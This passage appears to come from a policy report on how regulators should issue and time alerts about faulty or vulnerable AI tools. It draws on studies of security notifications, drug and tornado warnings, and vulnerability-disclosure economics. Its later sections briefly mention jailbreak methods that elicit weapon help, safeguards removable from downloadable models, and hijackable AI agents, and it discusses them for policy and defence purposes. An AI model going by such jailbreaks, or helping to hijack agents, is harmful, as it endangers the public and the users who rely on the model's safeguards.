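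Waymo's repeated recalls are a reason to keep collecting reports after a fix. The company knew where every car was and could update them all, but its robotaxis still drove into closed lanes months after the first recall. Retraining an AI model to stop one kind of error is no more certain to work, so a regulator would need to keep asking users whether the error has come back.

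## Do alerts change what people do?

Waymo could send new software to all its cars itself, but an agency that publishes an alert usually depends on strangers to read it, believe it and act. Researchers have tested how often people act on warnings, mostly by emailing them about security flaws in their websites and networks. In most of these tests, more than half the recipients did nothing that the researchers could detect, though the warnings did prompt a minority to act.

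To measure the effect of a warning, researchers need to know what people would have done without it. Owners update their software all the time, so the number of vulnerable machines can fall after an alert even if nobody read it. The most reliable method is to choose at random who gets the warning first, then compare them with those who have not yet received it.

Observational studies can mislead about how well alerts work. Some network operators fail to block outgoing traffic with forged addresses. Researchers who had notified such operators reported, from observational data alone, that fixes rose by about 50 per cent. In a later randomised trial with 2,320 operators, none of the notices produced a significant improvement.

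### The Heartbleed experiment

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software on a large share of the world's web servers. The flaw let attackers read a server's memory, which could include its secret keys. It was widely reported, and nearly all the most popular websites installed the fix within a day. Patching stalled after two weeks, with 2.4 per cent of servers that offered encrypted pages still vulnerable.

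Researchers scanned the internet for those servers on 24 April and looked up each network's address for abuse complaints. They left out devices that owners probably couldn't patch. That gave them 4,648 contacts, each responsible for about 46 vulnerable machines on average. On 28 April they emailed a randomly chosen half of the contacts a list of their vulnerable machines, an explanation and a link to a recovery guide. They emailed the other half on 7 May.

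Within a day, 20.6 per cent of the first group had started patching, against 10.8 per cent of the second group, which was still waiting for its emails. After eight days the figures were 39.5 and 26.8 per cent, so about one contact in eight had acted because of the email. The second group caught up after getting its own emails, and both groups levelled off at around 57 per cent.

These figures overstate how much the operators patched, because a contact with 46 vulnerable machines counted as a success after patching one. The experiment is still among the best evidence that a direct warning can have an effect beyond that of worldwide publicity.

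A small survey suggests why. All 17 operators who answered already knew about Heartbleed and had tried to deal with it. When explaining why some machines were still vulnerable, they most often said that they didn't control those machines directly or that their own scans had missed them. The email's list of machines was probably more useful to them than its description of the flaw. Similarly, a hospital might know that an AI tool is dangerous but not which of its departments use it.

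Heartbleed also showed that people may follow only the first step of advice that has several. Because keys might have leaked, administrators had to replace and revoke their security certificates after patching. In one large sample of websites, about 93 per cent had patched correctly within three weeks, but only 13 per cent had taken the other steps.

### Whom to tell and how much to say

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) varied the recipient and wording of security alerts in *You've Got Vulnerability*. They wrote to thousands of contacts about three problems: industrial control systems open to anyone on the internet, gaps in firewalls, and machines attackers were using to flood others with traffic. They emailed some alerts directly to the network's own contact. They sent others to the national CERT, or to US-CERT, a federal team whose work CISA later took over, and asked it to pass them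 on.

The table gives the share of contacts that had fixed at least one machine after two days. The first row covers those who got the most detailed email.

| Who received the warning | Firewall gaps | Exposed control systems |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own contact | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| The national CERT | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| US-CERT | 1.4% | 1.0% |

Networks in the US-CERT group did no better than those that got no warning. The researchers suspected that US-CERT had not forwarded the cases, and one national CERT that should have heard from US-CERT said it had received nothing. Some national CERTs passed the warnings on, but others apparently ignored them. The result is ten years old and may not describe today's agencies, but it gives agencies a reason to check what happens to the warnings they send through others.

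After two weeks, contacts who had received a detailed email directly were three times as likely to have fixed an exposed control system as those in a randomly chosen control group. For the firewall gaps, the ratio was 2.4, but that comparison is weaker because its baseline was the fix rate in the weeks before the emails. The researchers couldn't keep a control group for those gaps because they had to tell everyone about them before a related study came out. None of the emails had a measurable effect on the machines that were flooding others. Several earlier campaigns had already targeted the owners of those machines.

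The best version of the email got at most 18 per cent of contacts to act, and most of those who acted fixed only some of their machines. Nearly all the extra fixes came in the first few days. A month later the researchers wrote again to a random half of those who had done nothing, and the second email made no difference.

Detailed emails did about 55 per cent better than short ones after two days. The gap then narrowed, and it was not statistically significant. Emails translated into German or Dutch seemed to do worse, and some recipients said they had mistaken a translated email from an American university for phishing. Each of those groups had only about 30 to 70 contacts, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a national agency writing in its own language.

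### Warnings that never arrive

Website owners are even harder to reach than network operators. In early 2016, researchers in Germany tried to warn the owners of about 36,000 vulnerable websites and kept about 9,000 more sites as a control group. Most of the sites ran old versions of WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and a few hundred had flaws in their own code. They tried to reach owners through standard addresses such as "webmaster", the address in the site's registration record, the hosting company, and CERTs and similar bodies.

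Owners or intermediaries opened about 6 per cent of the reports. For half of the WordPress sites in the first group, every email bounced. The five largest hosting companies were responsible for 2,082 of the sites and opened none of the reports. Another host threatened to sue the researchers' university.

After a month, 25.8 per cent of the WordPress sites whose owners the researchers had tried to warn were no longer vulnerable, compared with 23.3 per cent of the control group. The effect on the other sites was larger, at 12.6 per cent compared with 2.2 per cent, partly because nobody else was telling those owners about the flaws. Luck also contributed, because one supplier's repair fixed nine of these sites, none of which happened to be in the control group. Without those nine, the 12.6 per cent would have been about 11 per cent.

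No channel was clearly the best. CERTs and similar bodies got the highest fix rate for flaws in sites' own code, which seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues. But one closed community of security specialists accounted for about half of the reports opened through that channel. Without that community, CERTs did roughly as well as the other channels.

Some of the same researchers then looked at where the warnings got lost. *Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 24,000 websites that either ran an old WordPress version or had left their private source code open to the public. One set of emails contained an image that loaded when someone opened the message. Each percentage below is a share of the row above it.

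| | Exposed source code | Old WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Sites emailed | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Somebody opened an email | 490 (32%) | 642 (27%) |
| Somebody then read the full report | 129 (26%) | 96 (15%) |
| The owner then fixed the problem | 96 (74%) | 32 (33%) |

The true number of opened emails is higher, because some email programs block the image used to track opening. Spam filters partly explain why emails went unopened. The image loaded for 10 per cent of recipients whose mail went through Google, compared with 37 to 45 per cent for other providers.

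The last row is more encouraging, since three quarters of the people who read about their exposed source code dealt with it. Owners of WordPress sites were less responsive. The researchers asked those who had read a report why they hadn't updated, and six of the 15 who replied thought the fix was unnecessary, some because they planned to stop using WordPress.

Stock and colleagues also tried to contact 364 of the sites whose owners had not responded, using post, phone, social media, web forms or email addresses found by hand. This took about 60 hours and led to 19 fixes, or roughly three hours per fix. Of the 20 owners of exposed source code they phoned, five went on to read the report. Nobody read it after being emailed at one of the 91 addresses found by hand.

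*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding reliable contact details on a large scale as a challenge for people who discover flaws. Fix rates also remain consistently low, according to *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of how hosting companies handle such notices internally. A government has an advantage over a university because it can demand a customer list from a company it regulates. But it can also have the same problem as a recipient of notices, as Services Australia did with OpenAI's email about Medicare.

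### Whether people trust the sender

Many recipients in the 2018 experiment thought the warning was a scam. Of the 193 people who completed the survey, 14 said that the sender was unfamiliar or had no established reputation, and others objected to the link in the email. Most respondents had fixed their sites, so people who distrusted the email enough to delete it are probably missing from the survey.

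Adding a cryptographic signature to prove who had sent the email did not raise the fix rate. Among owners of exposed source code, 22.5 per cent of those sent a signed email fixed the problem, compared with 25.8 per cent of those sent the same text unsigned. The signature may not have helped people who had never heard of the university. Stock and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with several different senders, in which the sender's reputation had no apparent effect on fix rates.

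For *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2021), Maass, Stöver and colleagues wrote to German website owners about a setting that put them in breach of data-protection law, randomly varying the sender, medium and argument. Across all versions, 56.6 per cent of owners fixed the setting, against 9.2 per cent of a control group. Among owners who received a letter from a legal research group presenting the setting as a compliance problem, 76.3 per cent fixed it, compared with 33.9 per cent of those who received an email from computer scientists about privacy. The most effective version combined a formal letter, a legal sender and the prospect of liability, so trust is only one possible reason it worked.

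Google's direct warnings also seem to have prompted owners of hacked websites to act. More than 75 per cent of the owners it contacted directly cleaned up their sites, a rate over 50 per cent higher than among owners who could only see the public warnings in browsers and search results. But the owners Google could contact had signed up for its service for webmasters, so they may already have been more attentive. They also had a strong incentive, because the browser warnings were driving visitors away.

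The randomised experiments produced very different results. The Heartbleed row counts contacts who had patched at least one machine after eight days, and the other rows count websites.

| Problem | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without one | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 |
| Old WordPress, 2016 | 25.8% | 23.3% | 2.5 |
| Flaws in sites' own code, 2016 | 12.6% | 2.2% | 10.4 |
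| Exposed source code, 2018 | 24.1% | 13.0% | 11.1 |
| Old WordPress, 2018 | 16.5% | 14.2% | 2.3 |
| Breach of data-protection law, 2021 | 56.6% | 9.2% | 47.4 |

Warnings had the least effect on outdated copies of WordPress. Many of those sites get updated without a warning, and the rest often belong to people who no longer maintain them. An agency that warns about an abandoned AI agent on an old laptop should expect a similarly weak response.

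### Public lists and federal deadlines

A public list can warn organisations without needing their email addresses. The best-known example is CISA's KEV catalogue of exploited flaws, and organisations fix the flaws on it faster than others. Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security weaknesses, studied 1.4 million organisations and found that listed flaws took a median of 174 days to fix, according to The Record. The Register reported a figure of 621 days for unlisted flaws.

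That is a ratio of about 3.5, but it doesn't measure the catalogue's effect. Flaws that attackers are already using tend to be in popular products and to get more attention from the press and the products' makers, so organisations would probably fix them faster even without the catalogue. A convincing test would compare listed flaws with equally serious ones that attackers were using but CISA had not yet listed.

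In Bitsight's data, organisations fixed flaws on CISA's list 2.5 times as fast if ransomware gangs were using them than if they weren't, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*. Both groups of flaws were on the list, so the listing itself can't explain the gap. Possible explanations include the greater danger, the publicity about ransomware and the label that CISA adds to those entries.

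Federal agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline. Dark Reading reported that they fixed these flaws 65 per cent faster than other sectors, while SC Media's *Accelerated patching found with CISA KEV catalog-listed flaws* reported that they were 63 per cent more likely to meet the deadline. Everyone can read the same list, so the deadline is a plausible cause of the difference, though agencies may also have more staff or better tools than a small charity. SC Media adds that 40 per cent of organisations not bound by the deadline still met it.

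Staff time limits what any list can do. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) describes an analysis of a billion repair records from 10,000 organisations by Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software. The organisations were closing about 400 million more cases a year than before, yet the share of critical flaws still open a week after disclosure had risen from 56 to 63 per cent. Both Qualys and Bitsight profit when customers worry about slow patching, so independent figures would be more convincing.

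Under an anti-ransomware programme, CISA also looks for internet-facing systems with flaws that ransomware gangs exploit and warns their owners individually. It sent 1,754 warnings in 2023, and owners patched, protected or disconnected the system in 852 cases, or 49 per cent. CISA had no control group, and some of those owners would have acted anyway. In the Heartbleed experiment, for example, more than a quarter of the contacts who had not yet been emailed had started patching within eight days.

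Some researchers have concluded that a message alone is too weak. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied quarantine, in which a vulnerable system stays cut off until its owner repairs it. Quarantine makes a warning almost impossible to overlook, but it requires a provider that controls the connection, and it would be a drastic step for a tool that a hospital uses every day.

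### What drug warnings show about side effects

Medicine has a longer record of public warnings than computing. In 2012 Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of the FDA's warnings about drug risks. Some warnings had quick, strong effects, but many had delayed effects or none. Most of the studies used insurance or pharmacy records to compare prescriptions before and after a warning, so other events could explain part of the changes.

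Doctors often responded to warnings in ways the FDA hadn't asked for. When a warning told them to monitor patients more closely, they tended to prescribe the drug less, while monitoring rose only slightly and briefly. Stopping a prescription is easier than arranging regular blood tests. Warnings about one group of patients also changed the treatment of others. Warnings about a specific drug led to particularly large falls in its use.

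The most disputed case is the FDA's warning, issued in 2003 and 2004, that antidepressants could increase suicidal thoughts in children and adolescents. Christine Lu and colleagues reported in 2014 that antidepressant use then fell 31 per cent below the earlier trend among adolescents, and also fell among adults, whom the warning did not cover. The evidence for this fall is much stronger than the evidence that it caused harm. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22 per cent among adolescents, which the researchers took as a sign of more suicide attempts. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of attempts, and the number of suicides did not change.

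An alert about the discharge tool could have similar side effects. A cautious hospital told to switch off the medicines list might drop the whole tool, and tired doctors would then write every letter by hand and make mistakes of their own. The regulator would need to count all medication errors after the alert, because the tool's errors could fall while others rose.

### No measurement of an AI alert

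Nobody appears to have published a study of whether a government alert about an AI product changed what its users did. The closest evidence comes from scans for exposed copies of OpenClaw. The March count was higher than the February one, but it was reported only three days after CNCERT's alert, the two counts used different methods, and downloads were surging. The counts therefore can't show whether the alerts slowed the growth in exposed copies or had no effect.

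Hugging Face's notice of July 2026 comes closest to a success, because it prompted OpenAI and apparently Anthropic to search their own records. But the notice came from a victim, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to look once it knew its own agents were responsible.

A CERT could run a better test fairly easily. It could scan for exposed copies of an agent such as OpenClaw, pick half of the owners at random, write to them a week before the rest, and scan again. That would measure the effect of direct notices about exposure, though a scan can't show whether owners have removed a malicious add-on or limited what the agent may do. A public alert is harder to test because nobody can keep it from a control group.

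When an AI tool runs on its maker's servers, the maker can see much more about how it is used. The company behind the discharge tool would know each morning how many hospitals still had the medicines list switched on, and a regulator could ask for that number before the alert and every day after it. Even without a control group, a sharp drop within hours of the alert would be good evidence that the alert caused it, since hospitals rarely switch off such a feature all at once for no reason.

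### Features of an effective alert

Some common advice about alerts is better supported by evidence than the rest. All of the evidence comes from software, websites and medicines, so applying it to AI is an inference.

| Feature | Support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It goes directly to someone able to act | Fairly strong | Direct emails beat CERTs in a randomised comparison, though a trusted community did well in another |
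| It names the affected systems | Moderate | Heartbleed emails listed machines and worked, but nobody tested the same email without the list |
| It explains the problem in detail | Weak to moderate | Detailed emails did better at first, but the difference was not significant |
| It asks for a step that is easy to take | Moderate, but indirect | Most sites patched Heartbleed and few replaced certificates; doctors cut prescriptions instead of monitoring |
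| It comes from a sender the reader trusts | Mixed | Surveys and one experiment support it; signed emails and an earlier experiment don't |
| It mentions a consequence of doing nothing | Moderate | Legal letters did very well in one experiment; federal agencies with deadlines fix flaws faster |
| The sender follows up | Weak for repeated emails | A second email failed in a randomised test |

The evidence on reminders, in the last row, conflicts. Among owners of exposed source code in the 2018 experiment, the gap between the warned and unwarned groups grew from 7 to 11 percentage points in the two weeks after a first reminder. A second reminder added nothing. Every owner in the warned groups got the reminders, so the growth could also have come from people who were slow to act on the first email. The randomised test by Li and colleagues is better evidence, and it suggests that repeating a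 message achieves little. Neither experiment tested phone calls in which an official asks what is preventing a fix, and Stock and colleagues made too few calls to show whether they help.

For the discharge tool, the regulator could therefore get the customer list from the maker and write to each hospital's chief pharmacist under its own name. The letter would give the installed version, include a phone number to verify the message, and ask only that the hospital switch off the medicines list. Two days later, the regulator's staff could phone the hospitals where the list was still on, which would probably be more useful than sending every hospital the same letter again.

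## When to warn: false alarms, delay and disclosure that helps attackers

In the discharge tool example, the regulator had a laboratory finding before it published its alert, but agencies often have to decide with less evidence. Suppose the regulator has only the pharmacist's report and two similar complaints, and the laboratory needs a week to test the tool. If the regulator warns at once and the tool turns out to be sound, hospitals will have given up a useful feature for nothing and may take the next alert less seriously. If it waits and the fault is real, more patients will get wrong doses.

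### A rule for deciding

A simple rule is to warn when

p × L × r > C

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss a warning would prevent, and C is the loss the warning itself would cause, including lost trust if it proves wrong.

Say the regulator puts p at 0.3. If the fault is real, it will cause $10 million of harm over the ten weeks before the maker would have fixed it anyway. An alert would avert a quarter of that, and would cost $500,000, mostly in doctors' time spent writing medicine lists by hand. The expected saving is 0.3 × $10 million × 0.25 = $750,000, so the regulator should warn. The answer depends heavily on r:

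| Share of the loss averted (r) | Expected saving when p = 0.3 | Lowest p that justifies the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.5 million | 10% |
| 0.25 | $750,000 | 20% |
| 0.1 | $300,000 | 50% |
| 0.025 | $75,000 | None |

In the last row, the alert would do more harm than good even if the regulator were certain of the fault. Such a low r is realistic, since warnings about old copies of WordPress raised the fix rate by only about 2.5 percentage points. The table understates the alert's value a little, because hospitals that ignore an alert don't spend time on handwritten lists either, so C falls along with r. People may also want to know about a danger they can't avoid. But if an agency can't tell its readers what to do, it will usually do more good by pressing the maker for a fix.

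*The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, at an annual cost of $2.7 billion. Those warnings covered whole counties, while a tornado crosses only a small part of one. Warnings for smaller areas save money because fewer people have to respond, and so do alerts that name the affected versions of an AI tool.

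The rule also gives a price for delay. Warning at once has an expected net benefit of $750,000 − $500,000 = $250,000. Suppose instead that the regulator waits a week for a test that settles the matter, and that the harm is spread evenly over the ten weeks. It loses a tenth of the possible saving but pays for an alert only if the fault is real:

0.3 × (0.9 × $2.5 million − $500,000) = $525,000

Waiting for the test result is better here, as it would be for any test that took less than about four and a half weeks. But if attackers were already exploiting a flaw and nearly half the harm would come in the first few days, the regulator should warn before the test is finished. It could also ask hospitals to double-check doses while the test runs, which would be much less disruptive than switching the feature off.

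### Why most flagged reports are false alarms

When an agency collects many reports, p will be low for most of them. Suppose it receives 10,000 reports a year, and 1 per cent describe a serious danger. Its triage staff catch 90 per cent of the serious reports and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
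| All reports | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged reports, or about 15 per cent, are serious. Harmless reports outnumber serious ones so heavily that most flags are false even though staff make few errors. In the example above, a flag alone would not justify an alert, because the regulator needed a p of at least 20 per cent. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would leave 81 serious reports and about 25 harmless ones, raising the serious share to 77 per cent, but it would miss another nine serious reports.

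If reading a report takes half an hour and checking a flagged one takes 15 hours, the agency needs nearly 14,000 hours of work a year, or about nine full-time staff. If legislators then widened the reporting duty and the agency received 90,000 more reports, only 50 of them serious, triage would flag about 5,100 reports in all, 135 of them serious. If the agency could still check only 585 flagged reports and chose them at random, it would find about 15 serious dangers a year, down from 90. In practice, officials would check the worst-looking reports first and find more than 15, but they would still need more staff to benefit from the wider duty.

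The dispute over reporting thresholds therefore depends heavily on which extra events a law makes reportable. If 30 of every 100 reports about AI agents breaking into other people's systems were serious, the same triage staff would be right about nearly 90 per cent of the reports they flagged.

Penalties for failing to report can increase the number of false alarms. Banks must report suspicious transactions and face fines if they fail to report money laundering. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) used a formal model to show that excessive fines push banks to report less and less suspicious transactions, so "more reports can mean less information". *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for early warnings about dangerous AI capabilities, raises the same worry about AI companies that face vague definitions and liability for not reporting.

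Regulators can enforce reporting rules through inspections as well as fines. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares Italian banks before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. An inspector can check whether a bank's reports make sense, whereas fines for failing to report encourage banks to report everything. AI regulators could likewise inspect how companies choose what to report.

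### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Tornado warnings offer some of the best evidence on false alarms, because records show which warnings were not followed by a tornado. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used differences in the false-alarm ratio across the United States to explain casualties from 1986 onwards. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the study found that tornadoes were deadlier where false alarms had recently been more common.

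In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) asked residents of the southeastern United States how they responded to warnings and reached a different result. Neither the number of warnings in a county nor its actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action. Residents had little idea what the ratio was, and those who thought it was high were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

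Deaths and injuries are more reliable evidence than people's accounts of their own behaviour. But places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, such as weaker housing, and a regression can't adjust for everything. The survey also casts doubt on the usual explanation, since people can't consciously discount warnings by a ratio they don't know, though they might still react to a few memorable false alarms. The evidence justifies raising C somewhat to account for lost trust, but not treating one mistaken alert as a disaster.

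Agencies can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they warn, but they then miss more real dangers. According to the Monitor's article, US tornado forecasters raised their threshold for warning while their skill stayed the same. They issued fewer false alarms, but they missed more storms and gave people less time to take cover.

Stating the uncertainty in a warning may help preserve trust. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reported that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found people were more likely to trust and follow winter weather warnings that gave a probability. An agency issuing an AI alert could similarly say that it thinks a fault is more likely than not and that it expects test results on Friday.

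Everyone can see when a forecast tornado doesn't come, but a company that updates its software after an AI alert seldom learns whether anyone would have attacked it, so it has less reason to feel misled. Unlike tornado warnings, however, AI alerts can concern a product whose maker can publicly dispute a mistake.

### Publication hurries makers and informs attackers

An alert about a flaw that attackers can exploit may increase the losses it is meant to prevent. Economists have studied how long to delay disclosing such flaws.

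The basic problem is that a maker pays for the fix while its customers suffer most of the attacks. In a simplified model, fixing a flaw in t days costs the maker $3.6 million divided by t, because hurrying is expensive. Attackers who already know about the flaw cost users $4,000 a day until the fix. The total cost is

3,600,000 / t + 4,000 × t

which is lowest at t = √(3,600,000 / 4,000) = 30 days. But if the maker bears only a quarter of its users' losses, it counts $1,000 a day instead of $4,000 and takes 60 days.

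Now suppose a coordinator promises to publish the details on day 30, and that publication would raise users' losses to $40,000 a day and the maker's share to $10,000 a day. Each day of delay beyond day 30 would save the maker less than $4,000 in engineering costs, so it finishes the fix on day 30 and releases it when the details are published.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, analysed this choice formally and concluded that neither secrecy nor instant publication is best, and that a coordinator can get fixes sooner by shortening the time software makers have before publication. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that early disclosure led makers to release patches earlier, and that they responded faster when CERT/CC disclosed the flaw. The effect is not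 obvious in the raw data. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the researchers' figures for 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity hurries makers. The original analysis is more convincing because it adjusts for differences between the flaws, which a simple plot can't do, but its result depends on those adjustments.

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) reports attacks on 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic that matched a known attack was a real one. The data cover 328 vulnerabilities during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined when a software maker patched a secret flaw, but fell when it patched one that was already public. Patching a secret flaw therefore seems to alert attackers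 to it, as Langflow's early public fix could have done. The data are more than 20 years old, and decoys don't attract attackers who pick a particular victim.

A later comparison, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that attacks spread faster and to more targets when everything was published at once than when disclosure was limited. According to a Temple University summary, the total number of attacks stayed about the same, but they came earlier. That helps users who patch quickly at the expense of those who need a month.

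Attackers are exploiting software flaws sooner. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, estimates that the average time from a patch to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and minus seven in 2025 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). A negative number means that exploitation began before the patch existed (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier. It also found that the median time from publication to a KEV listing had fallen.

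Embargoes may still work for most flaws, which Mandiant's average leaves out. The average includes only flaws that someone exploited, and it can fall below zero because of a few that spies used for months before a patch existed. But once an agency has evidence of attacks, secrecy mainly keeps the victims uninformed, and the agency should publish whatever protective steps exist without waiting for the patch.

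### When there is no patch, or no way to recall the model

The argument for a publication deadline holds only if the maker can produce a fix. If it can't, losses in the model rise from $4,000 to $40,000 a day once the deadline passes, and they stay there.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against applying conclusions about disclosing software flaws to AI. Makers can usually patch software within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Physical locks are a closer match for some AI flaws. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, so the publication taught burglars a method that many building owners couldn't afford to block.

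They suggest asking whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, whether a defence exists and how easily it would spread. The answers vary among AI flaws. A method that makes a chatbot give useful help with a weapon could work for months on several developers' models, so an agency should keep it out of a public alert. The wrong dose in a discharge letter causes harm without an attacker. Publishing the details would help hospitals and hardly anyone else, so the regulator has no reason to hold them back while the maker retrains its model.

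When anyone can download a model, telling its developer about a flaw before publishing it can improve the next version but not the copies already in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the safeguards on such models are easier to remove and that unresolved flaws pass into the products people build on them, although openness also lets more people look for flaws. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) advises researchers to give affected parties 60 to 90 days' notice where coordinated disclosure is possible, and for downloadable models to do their best to alert the developer or the platforms that host the files. A platform could put a warning on the download page, which would at least reach new users.

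A public alert that such a model's safeguards are weak gives attackers little help, because they can often remove the safeguards themselves. But a company that was relying on those safeguards may learn of the weakness from the alert.

### Warning some people first

An agency doesn't have to choose between silence and a public alert. It can first warn people who can reduce the danger, then publish.

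*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes such a system for AI models that become able to do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers and researchers would report the evidence to a coordinator in the US government, who would pass the important reports to "defenders" (agencies and companies able to prepare) before the public heard about them. In one hypothetical case, a developer finds a hacking capability before releasing a model, and the government uses the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

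Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026. It kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public and gave about 50 partners access so that they could fix their own software first. It also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious and confirmed 90.6 per cent as genuine flaws, compared with 15 per cent in the triage example. The volunteers who maintain the projects still couldn't keep up. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to slow down. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so the number patched was bound to rise.

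Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger when the project was almost five months old. Of 26,153 findings, only about 10 per cent had entered the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed, although Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. Where both ratings were available, the model had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws as serious, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3 per cent that way. An agency that relied on the model's ratings would therefore often set L too high. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but his figures come from Anthropic's records.

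The ledger also lists 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other people were finding the same flaws, attackers could be too, so each week a flaw is kept private carries some risk.

Restricted warnings also favour large organisations, which are the easiest to put on a list, over the small hospital that may need help most. And they can leak. If each of 50 recipients has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the warning in a month, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. With 500 recipients it is over 99 per cent.

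If a flaw let attackers take over an AI agent, a CERT could first warn the maker and the cloud companies that install the agent for customers. A week later it could tell hospitals and other exposed users how to limit what the agent can do, and then publish the same advice. It would hold back the technical details until most users had the fix. The CERT would need to set a date for each stage, but it should publish the advice immediately if the warning leaked or attacks began.
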